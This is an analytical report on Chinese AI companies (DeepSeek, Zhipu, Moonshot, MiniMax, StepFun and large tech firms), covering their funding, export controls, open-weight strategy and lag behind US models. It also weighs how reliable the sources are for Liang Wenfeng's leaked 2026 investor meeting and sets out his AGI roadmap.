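# Stated missions and safety stances of Chinese frontier AI labs

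## The companies and the terms they use

Chinese companies make some of the world's most capable large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The main developers are five start-ups (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun) and four established internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu). Their chief foreign rivals are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several leaders of the Chinese companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They have given their reasons in interviews, letters to staff and, in one case, a meeting with investors whose transcript appeared in July 2026. Some have also made promises about safety. All the Chinese companies are subject to their government's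 laws and plans for AI.

### The start-ups

Liang Wenfeng, who made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and still runs it. The company became famous around the start of 2025 with its R1 model, and released its V4 models in 2026. It took no outside money for three years. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the first outside round, in June 2026, raised around 50 billion yuan and valued the company at about $59 billion. Liang supplied some 20 billion yuan himself, which lets him keep control of the company.

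A second, larger round followed in the autumn. It raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to figures from the American outlet The Information relayed by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* ("details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding emerge"). State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, against 2% in the first round. DeepSeek had published no details by late November, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirms part of the account from company registration records, which list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. The round implied a company value of about $86 billion, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion*. DeepSeek has also hired a securities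 firm to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its co-founder Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, speaks for its long-term aims. Its models are called GLM, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as the latest of them in September 2026. Zhipu's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported that they had risen twelvefold by mid-July, after a brief peak in late June when the company was worth more than $128 billion. By early September its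 market value had fallen to $66 billion.

That September figure comes from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), which is mainly about Moonshot AI, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it. Its value rose from $31.5 billion to around $50 billion within a few months of 2026, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (2026). It hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. To get this far, it had to dismantle a corporate structure with an overseas holding company, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The listing could still be delayed because Chinese agencies have reportedly opened data-security investigations involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek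 (Kitson, 2026).

MiniMax, from Shanghai, makes language models and video generators. Its founder, Yan Junjie, took it public in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu, but its shares have done much worse than Zhipu's since. On 13 July 2026, MiniMax's shares fell 17% to their lowest price since the listing. StepFun, also from Shanghai, is the least known abroad of the five companies. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded it in 2023, and its backers include Tencent and Shanghai state funds. Its models are called Step.

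### The large companies

For the other four developers, AI is one business among several. Alibaba, under its chief executive Eddie Wu, sells goods online and rents out computing power, and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its Qwen models are among the world's most widely used open models; Tunguz dates the preview of a very large one, Qwen 3.8, to 19 July 2026. Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok. Its research division, Seed, develops its models, which the public can use through the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, under its co-founder Pony Ma, runs the messaging and payment app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and is listed in Hong Kong. Baidu, under its co-founder Robin Li, runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models and is listed in New York and Hong Kong.

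Some of these nine companies are linked by investment. Tencent has put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds and owns part of Moonshot, while its own Hunyuan models compete with both. The list also leaves out some developers, including Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones. A Xiaomi model was among those displaced when Moonshot's newest model went to the top of the open-model rankings in October 2026.

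Ownership affects how to interpret what these people say about their missions. Liang can tell investors that he cares about little besides AGI because he put more money into the first round than anyone else and does not depend on their approval. When the co-founder of a listed company writes to staff about AGI and the letter reaches a newspaper within two days, shareholders are part of the audience, whether or not he intended it.

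### What the words mean

People in the field have no agreed definition of AGI. Jiang's report on DeepSeek explains it as the point "when AI matches human capabilities". In a July 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, Tang Jie defined it as "the aggregation of all human intelligence". A company could reach AGI by the first standard and still be far from it by the second. Tang's standard is close to what others call superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. AGI here has the sense given in the opening paragraph unless a leader defines it differently. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

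A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. A developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives access only through an app or a paid connection that it controls. Chinese companies usually call their open-weight models "open source", although that term traditionally means releasing more than the weights, such as the code and data needed to rebuild the model.

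Whether a company releases a model openly affects both revenue and safety. Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open model to customers without its maker, so Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of the revenue if they host its Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. If someone finds a dangerous use after release, the maker of a closed model can block that use or cut off the user, but the maker of an open model can't recall the copies people already have. Users can also retrain an open model to stop it from refusing requests.

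A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The second part is what constrains the company. For example, a company might commit to withholding a model's weights if tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Such tests are called safety evaluations, and a company can run many of them without stating what result would stop a release. A company can also sign a voluntary commitment, a public pledge that no law enforces, to write a framework later.

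A lab's theory of a good outcome is its account, stated or implied, of how its work leads to a world it would consider a success. Few labs write one down, so readers have to infer it from what the lab says, builds and declines to build.

Heron is an invented company whose founder says in interviews that every village clinic should have the help of a good doctor. It builds small models that run on cheap phones, and it publishes the weights. It has the staff to work on AI that speeds up AI research but chooses not to. On this evidence, Heron sees success as diffusion (the spread of AI into ordinary use), and its plans don't depend on a decisive advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to set terms for everyone else). If Heron stopped publishing weights in the month its model became the best in the world, this reconstruction of its aims would need to be reconsidered. The founder may never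 have fully believed the story about the clinics, or a ministry or large investor may have intervened.

What a lab does not build is the weakest of these clues. Heron, for example, may have stayed out of AI research automation on principle or because it lacked the chips.

### Export controls and scarce computing power

Chinese labs are short of advanced chips. Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the best come from American designers, above all Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most advanced ones to China, along with much of the machinery for making them. It has changed the limits several times since, and Chinese companies have got by on stockpiles, weaker chips, rented capacity abroad and domestic alternatives from Huawei and others. DeepSeek doubled the target of its second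 funding round partway through, according to figures relayed by 杨, partly because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising and partly as insurance against an AI bubble. Two Chinese chipmakers, SMIC and ChangXin Memory, were among the investors. At Moonshot, demand for Kimi K3 strained the company's computing capacity. The shortage affects nearly everything the leaders say. It gives them practical reasons to praise efficient design, put off consumer products, and publish weights so that others can run the models on their own machines. They may also sincerely believe in all of these things, and their words alone rarely show which reason came first. The leaders also know that American officials read their statements. Complaining about chips suggests that the export controls work, while playing down the shortage suggests that they are pointless, so neither kind of remark is a neutral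 report of how much computing power a company has.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

In December 2026 the best open-weight model in the world was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Raschka took each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The leading model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

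The 93 days include some waiting, because a lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the next release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days by the same arithmetic. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index that day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Within weeks, newer American models had pulled ahead again.

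The gap has been about three months for some time. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of around three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these estimates.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, meaning here the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* sets out Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, dated 16 October 2026. The estimate covers open-weight models from any country, but the best of them was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so it serves as a figure for China too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar result with slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier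 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these figures compare publicly available models. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, and a Chinese company that keeps its best model closed does not appear in the open-weight figures.

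## What the public record consists of and how far it can be trusted

A founder's reasons for building AGI are harder to check than a benchmark score, which anyone can verify by running the test again. The only evidence for them is what he said, whom he said it to and what his company then did. For the Chinese labs, most of that evidence is in Chinese, and much of what English readers see has been translated, summarized by a newspaper, or both.

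### The kinds of source

The fullest statements come from long interviews. Liang Wenfeng gave two, in May 2023 and July 2024, to 暗涌 ("undercurrent"), a publication of the business outlet 36Kr. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("this 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"; 姚, 2026) calls them the most complete public text for understanding him. An on-the-record interview shows what a leader was willing to say publicly on a given date, but he chose the interviewer and may have approved the text. He has less control on a panel because his rivals are sitting next to him. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* prints the full transcript of one panel below a summary, so readers can compare the two.

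Letters to staff are less candid than they look. A letter that reaches the press as fast as Tang Jie's did works much like a press release, and it shows how the company wants employees and shareholders to see its plans.

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before their shares could trade in Hong Kong, where directors are liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. This makes the prospectuses good sources on revenue, ownership and known business risks. They are poorer sources on mission, because a court could test little in a statement about pursuing AGI. Investor calls after a listing are more promotional. On MiniMax's first results call as a public company, which Futu transcribed, founder Yan Junjie described 2025 as a year of "building a solid foundation" and listed the company's products.

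Founders who speak to officials tend to borrow the government's phrases. Such speeches show what a company thinks officials want to hear, and officials may later hold the company to them, but readers can't tell from the speeches alone whether a founder means what he or she says or is just being polite.

Technical papers are the best evidence of what a lab has built, particularly when it also publishes the weights and outsiders can test its claims. Secondary accounts can still distort them. In early 2025, DeepSeek published an analysis of one day's traffic to its V3 and R1 models. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that revenue would have been $562,027 if every user had paid R1's prices, against $87,072 for renting the chips. DeepSeek added that its real revenue was far lower, since many people used the models free or at a discount.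 ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, presents the same figure as what R1 actually earned on an average day, "at a 545% profit margin". The margin is calculated correctly, but the essay omits the condition that every user paid R1's prices.

### The leaked investor meeting

The transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors is the richest source on any Chinese lab's aims, but one of the least reliable. It began to spread as a 42-page PDF on the night of 22 July. According to a note in the file, the audio recording was named "deepseek 0520.m4a", which suggests a date of 20 May, and lasted about 3 hours 44 minutes. The compiler dated the text 16 July. The note also says that software transcribed the speech and an AI tidied the result, that the speakers are not labelled, and that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign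 sites for the original audio but did not find it.

Nobody has publicly admitted to making the recording or passing it on. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere, which had already written about the meeting in June, published 52 of Liang's remarks late on 22 July in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("what did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"). It had gathered them from several sources and warned that some wording might differ from the original. IT之家's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) ("contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting exposed") credited elsewhere with releasing the record, but the list and the PDF are separate documents. Many of the remarks match the PDF almost word for word, so both may come from one recording, in which case they count as a single source.

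The strongest confirmation comes from the newspaper National Business Daily. Its reporters 李 and 温 (2026) write in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("what did Liang Wenfeng talk about in 3 hours 44 minutes behind closed doors?") that they obtained the record and took it to an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. It is unclear whether anyone there checked all 34,000 characters or only recognised the gist. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions. Three days later, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the company had not confirmed the document, and EconoTimes still had no confirmation to cite in late October.

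姚 also cites a Bloomberg report from before the leak, dated 22 May, two days after the date on the recording. In it, unnamed people described what DeepSeek had been telling potential investors. They said that its managers put breakthrough research ahead of short-term revenue, and that Liang repeated his commitment to open source and AGI at one or more investor meetings. The PDF did not yet exist, so these people could not have copied it. Their account supports the main themes of the record, but not any particular sentence in it.

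Many Chinese readers accepted the PDF because it sounded like Liang, but 姚 explains that this proves little. Liang's public manner (huge goals, modest claims about himself, no geniuses on the team) is so familiar that a forger could imitate it, and the better a document fits that image, the less readers question it. In a few passages that fit the image less well, Liang says that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive, and that some departments need a stricter hierarchy. A forger inventing an idealist would have had less reason to write those lines, so they are modest evidence that the record is genuine.

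On balance the meeting almost certainly happened, and the record probably gives Liang's main arguments correctly. Single words and figures deserve much less trust.

### What the leak did to the fundraising

DeepSeek was seeking its second round of outside funding when the PDF appeared, and Bloomberg reported that the company then suspended the round. According to the summary in China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026), DeepSeek had told some investors orally, talks were continuing and the round might resume. Bloomberg had not verified the remarks themselves. A Chinese summary by 杨 gives Liang's displeasure at the coverage as one reason for the pause, without ruling out others. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, gives the order of events but no cause. In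 ChinaTalk's later retelling, Liang was "reportedly so furious" that he had stopped the round and also postponed the stock-market listing.

Someone inside DeepSeek disputed all this, telling Sina Technology that reports of the leak affecting the round were not credible and that most outside news about the company was false or guesswork. The company made no official statement. Any disruption in July was temporary, since the round closed in the autumn at about ten times the minimum that DeepSeek had been seeking before the leak. If Liang was angry, that suggests a real meeting had leaked, but it doesn't show that the PDF quotes him accurately, because people also get angry at being misquoted.

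ChinaTalk infers that the leaker did not fully trust Liang's plan. But an admirer might also have shared the file, which was very well received on Chinese social media, according to Feng.

### Errors in transmission

Some errors are easy to catch. At least one English-language page put DeepSeek's first funding round at 500 billion yuan, where other sources have 50 billion. The likely cause is the Chinese counting unit 亿, which means 100 million and has no English equivalent. 中华网's *梁文锋：不追求成为下一个字节或腾讯 克制与开源的战略选择* (2026) ("not seeking to become the next ByteDance or Tencent") gives the sum as 500亿, or 50 billion, and reading 亿 as "billion" makes it ten times too large. The same article values DeepSeek before the investment at 3,675亿, or 367.5 billion yuan, so a round of 500 billion would have exceeded the value of the whole company.

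Reports also disagree about when the meeting took place. 中华网 places it after the first funding round had closed, and the Hangzhou journalist 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* ("AGI is the goal, no hurry to grab sesame seeds now"), places it during the second. On 20 May, however, the first round was still open. The timing matters because a founder may talk differently to people who are still deciding whether to invest. Feng calls the listeners potential investors, but in the record Liang already talks about what 50 billion yuan could and couldn't buy, and says the funding has made his staff less likely to leave. Perhaps the investors had agreed the sum but had not all signed.

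A single wrong character in a transcript can reverse a sentence's meaning. The PDF text that 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting") reproduces contains the phrase 不开源这个事, "not open-sourcing", in a passage about giving up profit for something larger. Taken literally, the passage has Liang calling secrecy a concession to the public. Elsewhere's version of the remark is 开源就是让利, "open-sourcing means giving up some profit", which fits the rest of his argument. The speech-recognition software probably added a 不 ("not") that he didn't say or misplaced one from another clause. The PDF also has Liang cutting the price of a model called "DDCP", which 姚 suspects is another recognition error.

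Other differences are subtler. In 李 and 温's version, a model that can keep learning after training may bring a "singularity", the point at which AI can develop its own successors. The version by elsewhere has "gradual singularity", which makes the forecast one of continuous rather than sudden change. Liang says in a later answer that he sees no critical point on the way to AGI, so "gradual" is probably closer to what he meant.

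The hardest case is in an English translation that the research firm Momentum Works published in its newsletter, The Low Down. An investor asks Liang how to divide researchers between an unsolved problem and the safer goal of a coding agent that reaches "the MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. The translators say Miles is DeepSeek's own software for training models. That makes little sense, because a coding agent can't reach the level of training software, and it doesn't explain "office".

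A better guess is that the speakers were naming two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Opus. "Opus" sounds like "office", and "Mythos" could have become both "MILES" and "MIS". The meaning also fits, since Mythos is the stronger model and so the less certain target. The Chinese excerpts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("the best lines from Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character funding meeting") include part of the same answer, about research needing ideas more than chips, but not the sentence with the names, so this reading remains an inference. If it is right, Liang was measuring DeepSeek against particular American rivals, which is not clear from the published translation.

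### What to make of silence

ChinaTalk observes that in four hours "the dangers of potential AGI never come up", and suggests that Liang may be less worried about them than others are. This inference from silence depends on how likely he would have been to mention the dangers if they worried him.

A founder's silence about AGI is weak evidence that they aren't worried about it if the setting is an investor meeting, but much stronger evidence in a company document about the risks of its models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried founder would leave AGI out of an investor meeting 80% of the time, and an unworried founder 98% of the time. A reader who began at 50% should then move only to 55% in favour of "not worried". If a worried founder would leave AGI out of the risk document just 10% of the time, and an unworried one still 98%, the same silence should move the reader from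 50% to about 91%.

The investors' interests help explain the silence. In the thirteen exchanges that The Low Down translated, they asked about timelines, data, costs and organisation, and none asked whether AGI could be dangerous. The topic closest to safety is hallucination, in which a model produces confident but false statements, and Liang treats it as a low-priority product problem. The record may also be incomplete, because 虎嗅网's text begins in the middle of a sentence.

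On the other hand, Liang chose the topics for the first two and a half hours. He described models that would develop their own successors, which many Western researchers consider the most dangerous prospect in the field, and he presented this as a step toward AGI. He could naturally have added a brief word of caution there. His silence is some evidence that danger doesn't figure much in how he thinks about AGI, and better evidence that he didn't consider it part of the case for investing. It isn't evidence of what DeepSeek's staff test for.

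Political caution is another possible explanation, but it fits more delicate subjects, such as chips and the state, better than AI safety. Chinese company leaders can discuss safety in public, and Tang Jie named it as a priority in a letter to Zhipu's staff. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", a remark that could cause trouble with both governments. ChinaTalk gives the phrase only in English, so the reader can't judge how close the translation is. In The Low Down's translation, Liang also says that the government "won't give me a single cent", although a state AI fund invested in the first round. 姚 quotes the sentences on either side of that remark but omits the remark itself, perhaps out of caution or perhaps just because an editor was saving space.

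### Who chooses what readers see

李 and 温 published two versions of their summary on 23 July. The first, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) ("the 7,300-character version"), appeared just before 5 p.m. and includes Liang's remark that Zhipu's open-source policy feels forced. In the 7:45 p.m. version, he says only that Zhipu's policy is not quite the same as DeepSeek's. Elsewhere's 52 remarks omit the "forced" comment but include his offer to help Zhipu and other rivals do better, which makes him seem more generous than he does in the 7,300-character version.

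Nearly all English readers depend on translators' choices about what to include and emphasize. The Low Down left out Liang's opening talk, noted that parts of the record were sensitive, and picked the questions that mattered most to investors. ChinaTalk focused more on his beliefs and on DeepSeek's standing with Beijing.

Leaders of Western labs publish long essays in English, under their own names, about how AI could benefit or harm humanity. These essays are polished for publication, and recruits, customers and regulators will read them. Comparing one with a Chinese lab leader's leaked investor meeting makes the Western leader look thoughtful and the Chinese leader careless, but part of the difference comes from the type of document. Comparing two investor pitches would be fairer, but Western pitches seldom leak at this length.

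### Three tests

Three questions help to decide how much weight to give a statement in this record. The first is whether the speaker has repeated it over years, which counts most when their circumstances have changed in that time. In the 2024 interview, Liang said DeepSeek's goal was AGI. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company then, and it had no outside investors to please. He was still stating the same goal in 2026, when the company had many outside investors.

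A statement is also more credible if making it or acting on it required a sacrifice. Liang put 20 billion yuan into the first funding round, which is evidence that he believes in the company's direction. Publishing model weights is weaker evidence of his ideals than it would be if rivals were taking his customers as a result. He told the investors that open release has no effect on DeepSeek's business as long as the company keeps its profits modest, because other firms can't run the models as cheaply.

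The last question is whether the speaker has said the same thing to more than one audience. A leader who gives investors, staff, officials and foreign researchers the same account is probably not tailoring it to any of them. The same test applies to silence. DeepSeek's public mission statement, about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, doesn't mention danger either, so the presence of investors is less likely to fully explain the silence at the May meeting.

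## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng on AGI, research and open models

Liang has explained DeepSeek's purpose at length three times: in interviews with 暗涌 (Waves) in May 2023 and July 2024 and, according to the leaked record, at the May 2026 investor meeting. Each time he named AGI as the goal, but his reasons for pursuing it changed, and his attitude to outside money changed even more.

### Three accounts of the same goal

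In 2023, Liang's reason for pursuing AGI was curiosity. He told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt, "so for us it was a question of how, not why". He also wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking may be a process of putting language together, in which case human-like AGI could grow out of language models. He could offer no commercial reason, since basic research earns a poor return. He compared buying thousands of chips to a family buying a piano because they can afford it and there are people in the house who are eager to play.

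By July 2024 Liang had added a national reason. In ChinaTalk's translation of the second interview, he says that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He says that for thirty years Chinese companies waited for better hardware and software from abroad and made their money on applications. To him, the gap that mattered was between originality and imitation, not the year or two by which Chinese AI was often said to be behind.

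Basic research also had a practical purpose. Liang estimated that weaker designs and training methods doubled the computing power that the best Chinese models needed compared with the best foreign ones, and that learning less from the same data doubled it again, to four times as much. Building applications on a copied design, as most Chinese companies then did with Meta's Llama, would not narrow that gap. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, had a new design that cut one large use of memory to 5–13% of the usual amount, and customers paid about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

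In 2026 Liang spoke to investors of "enormous goodwill toward the world" and of doing something useful for humanity. The translation is from Wu (2026), *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, a blog post with 118 of his remarks and a comment on each. He also argued on financial grounds that AGI will be worth so much that even a small share will be plenty, so a lab should work on its chances of getting there and worry about its share later. He put products second because they go out of date so quickly. He said a debate about business models half a year earlier would have produced a plan for advertising and online shopping that would already be useless. He compared the chatbot users that everyone had fought over in 2025 to sesame seeds, and said the watermelons were still to come.

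His view of China's role shifted as well. In 2024 he wanted Chinese companies to invent new things. In 2026 he predicted that China would be the world's cheapest producer of AI and, thanks to its electricity and chip factories, the largest. These views are compatible if Chinese labs invent the methods that make AI cheap, as DeepSeek did with V2. But in 2026 he sounded more at ease with being behind. He described DeepSeek as one to two years behind America with a twentieth of the computing power, and hoped to cut the lag to three to six months. Wu notes that Liang's figures for the lag are inconsistent. All of them are longer than the three or four months found in benchmark comparisons of released models, perhaps because he was thinking of unreleased American models.

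### Funding, revenue and a listing

| | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside funding | Talks to possible funders, but finds venture capitalists too impatient | No plans "in the short term" | First round under way |
| Revenue | No commercial case for the research | A small profit on sales, which are a sideline | Perhaps several hundred million dollars from business customers this year |
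| Listing | Does not come up | Interviewer mentions reports of one; Liang answers only about funding | Selling access to models could support a listed company even if research stalled |

Liang was looking for funders in 2023, and in 2024 he ruled out fundraising only for the time being. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, he turned investors away. GZERO Media, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, names Tencent and Alibaba among them and says that he was wary of money that might change the free and open release of the models. A Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) published in translation says the 2026 funding round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", but the interviews don't contain so strict a rule.

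Tencent invested a year later. Sinocism lists it as the largest outside investor in the first round, ahead of CATL (5 billion yuan); NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital (3 billion each); and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (1 billion). Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), reported a valuation of roughly $52 billion. Other reports give $59 billion. The difference is about the size of the round, so the lower figure probably excludes the new money. Within weeks DeepSeek was seeking more funding at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion), according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

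Liang wanted to spend the money on chips, ideally all of it within six months, because a chip earns back its price in ten months while money in the bank earns about 2% a year. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, and Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000. In 2024 he had said that DeepSeek's problem was never money but the bans on chip exports. Now he attributed the American lead to both.

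The round also helped him keep his staff. He told the investors that losing people was DeepSeek's biggest risk, and that stock options (the right to buy shares later at a set price) had greatly reduced it. Options are worth more to employees when outside investors have just valued the company highly.

The introduction to the 2024 interview praised DeepSeek as the only one of seven Chinese start-ups to give up "wanting it all", meaning research and business together. Asked in 2026 how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets, Liang replied, in The Low Down's translation, "we want it all". He still put research first, but said DeepSeek could pay for everything it does with about a billion dollars of yearly revenue.

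### The road to AGI

Liang described progress in AI as a ladder on which each rung depends on the ones below. The language model is the bottom rung. The rung for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He said this took models past the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but still didn't produce AGI. The rung for 2026 is the agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. He expects agents to solve every problem within their reach and still be unable to replace an employee.

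Liang said today's models already outdo people if they get complete instructions and all the background, but nobody can supply all the background. In his example, a manager asks someone who joined two months ago to fetch Xiao Wang. The employee knows who that is, having kept learning since the first day. A model hasn't, so it needs to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for when approaching him. With continual learning, a model could spend two months in a company as a new employee does, and Liang thinks it could then replace anyone.

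He gave no date for this. He said that nobody in the world had found a method that works, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but no success yet. He called the search a lucky dip, because anyone can reach in and nobody knows who will pull out a prize. DeepSeek leaves its staff time for this search. ChinaTalk reports that assigned work should fill no more than half of their hours, and that they may spend the rest on whatever research interests them.

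The next stage is AI that develops its own successor. In Liang's sequence, continual learning leads to this stage, because a model that can keep learning can do everything a person can, including AI research. One investor treated the two stages as the same thing. Wu objects that the step from continual learning to AI research is bigger than it sounds, since a model may remember every correction and still not know which research questions are worth asking. Liang may have seen this difficulty, because at another point in the meeting he put a separate stage after continual learning, in which the model asks its own questions.

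Liang would have DeepSeek work on robots last. He said ordinary people don't need a computer but do need housework done and someone to look after them in old age, so DeepSeek's endpoint may be embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. He thinks starting with robots would be exhausting, whereas a model that can already do research could design them itself. He likes this order because each stage leaves people with little new work to do, and he joked that DeepSeek could follow it without overtime.

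Liang's working definition of AGI comes from this roadmap. Leaving robots aside, he hopes AGI can build the next version of the model. This is narrower than the usual definition, since a system could do it without being much use to a lawyer or a nurse.

When an investor asked whether the process had a critical point, Liang said it had none but was non-linear. AI speeds up AI research a little today, and better models will speed it up more, so progress accelerates without any single release changing everything. The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit this acceleration. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, six for the researchers' thinking and programming and six for running experiments on scarce chips. If AI makes the researchers' part ten times faster, the total falls to 6.6 months, and no further improvement in that part can bring it below six. Wu also points out that ten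 times as many ideas are little help without the chips to test them. This limit would affect DeepSeek sooner than its American rivals, which have far more chips.

Liang presented all this as a way to save effort. Two months later, more than a thousand employees of Western labs asked the US government to back tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, a step Liang was looking forward to. The organisers did not accept signatures from people at Chinese companies, according to the blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* (2026).

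### Useful to DeepSeek first

The roadmap also explains why DeepSeek's first aim for each new model is to make it useful to the company's own researchers, a priority Liang admitted sounds odd. If the model helps them, the next one arrives sooner, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. In May 2026 the models could not yet work alone, but he was already sure that DeepSeek needed them. Coding agents therefore come before agents for finance or medicine. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, points out that coding agents serve both DeepSeek's products and its research.

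Liang expects that what suits DeepSeek will probably suit everyone else. That may not hold for hallucination, which he treats as a low priority. A programmer can run the code and see that the model was wrong, but someone asking about a medicine can't test the answer that way.

DeepSeek gives video generation no priority. Liang called it a good business that has nothing to do with the main line of intelligence, and he rejects 3D generation for the same reason. He said that after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, companies of every size rushed to build one, and the small companies later gave theirs up.

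He was more careful about world models, systems that predict how a physical scene will change. He said the term is vague and that such models aren't what matters most at this stage. He argued that a lab can work out how to train models, and how to make them learn continually, without images or video. A model trained without them can't do some tasks, but this doesn't invalidate a method that works on text. Image understanding can be added later as a component, much like search, and DeepSeek plans to build it into the successors of V4. ChinaTalk reports that he called world models "irrelevant" to higher intelligence, but it omits his qualifier "at this stage".

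The choice fits his 2023 conjecture that thinking is a language process, and it depends on that conjecture being right. An investor pointed out that language is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, while evolution took billions of years to produce everything that came before it, so AI might eventually have to learn about the physical world. Liang agreed but left that for last. He is betting that a model trained mainly on text can become a good enough researcher to work out the rest. Success in mathematics and programming only partly supports this bet, because a computer can easily check answers in both fields, whereas someone has to test a household robot in a real kitchen.

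### The case for open weights

In 2023 Liang wanted to share DeepSeek's results so that even the maker of a small app could use large models cheaply, and a few companies would not monopolise the technology. By 2026 he had a fuller argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Open release makes staff proud, which helps DeepSeek to recruit and keep them.
2. It builds up a community of developers, chipmakers and other companies that DeepSeek needs.
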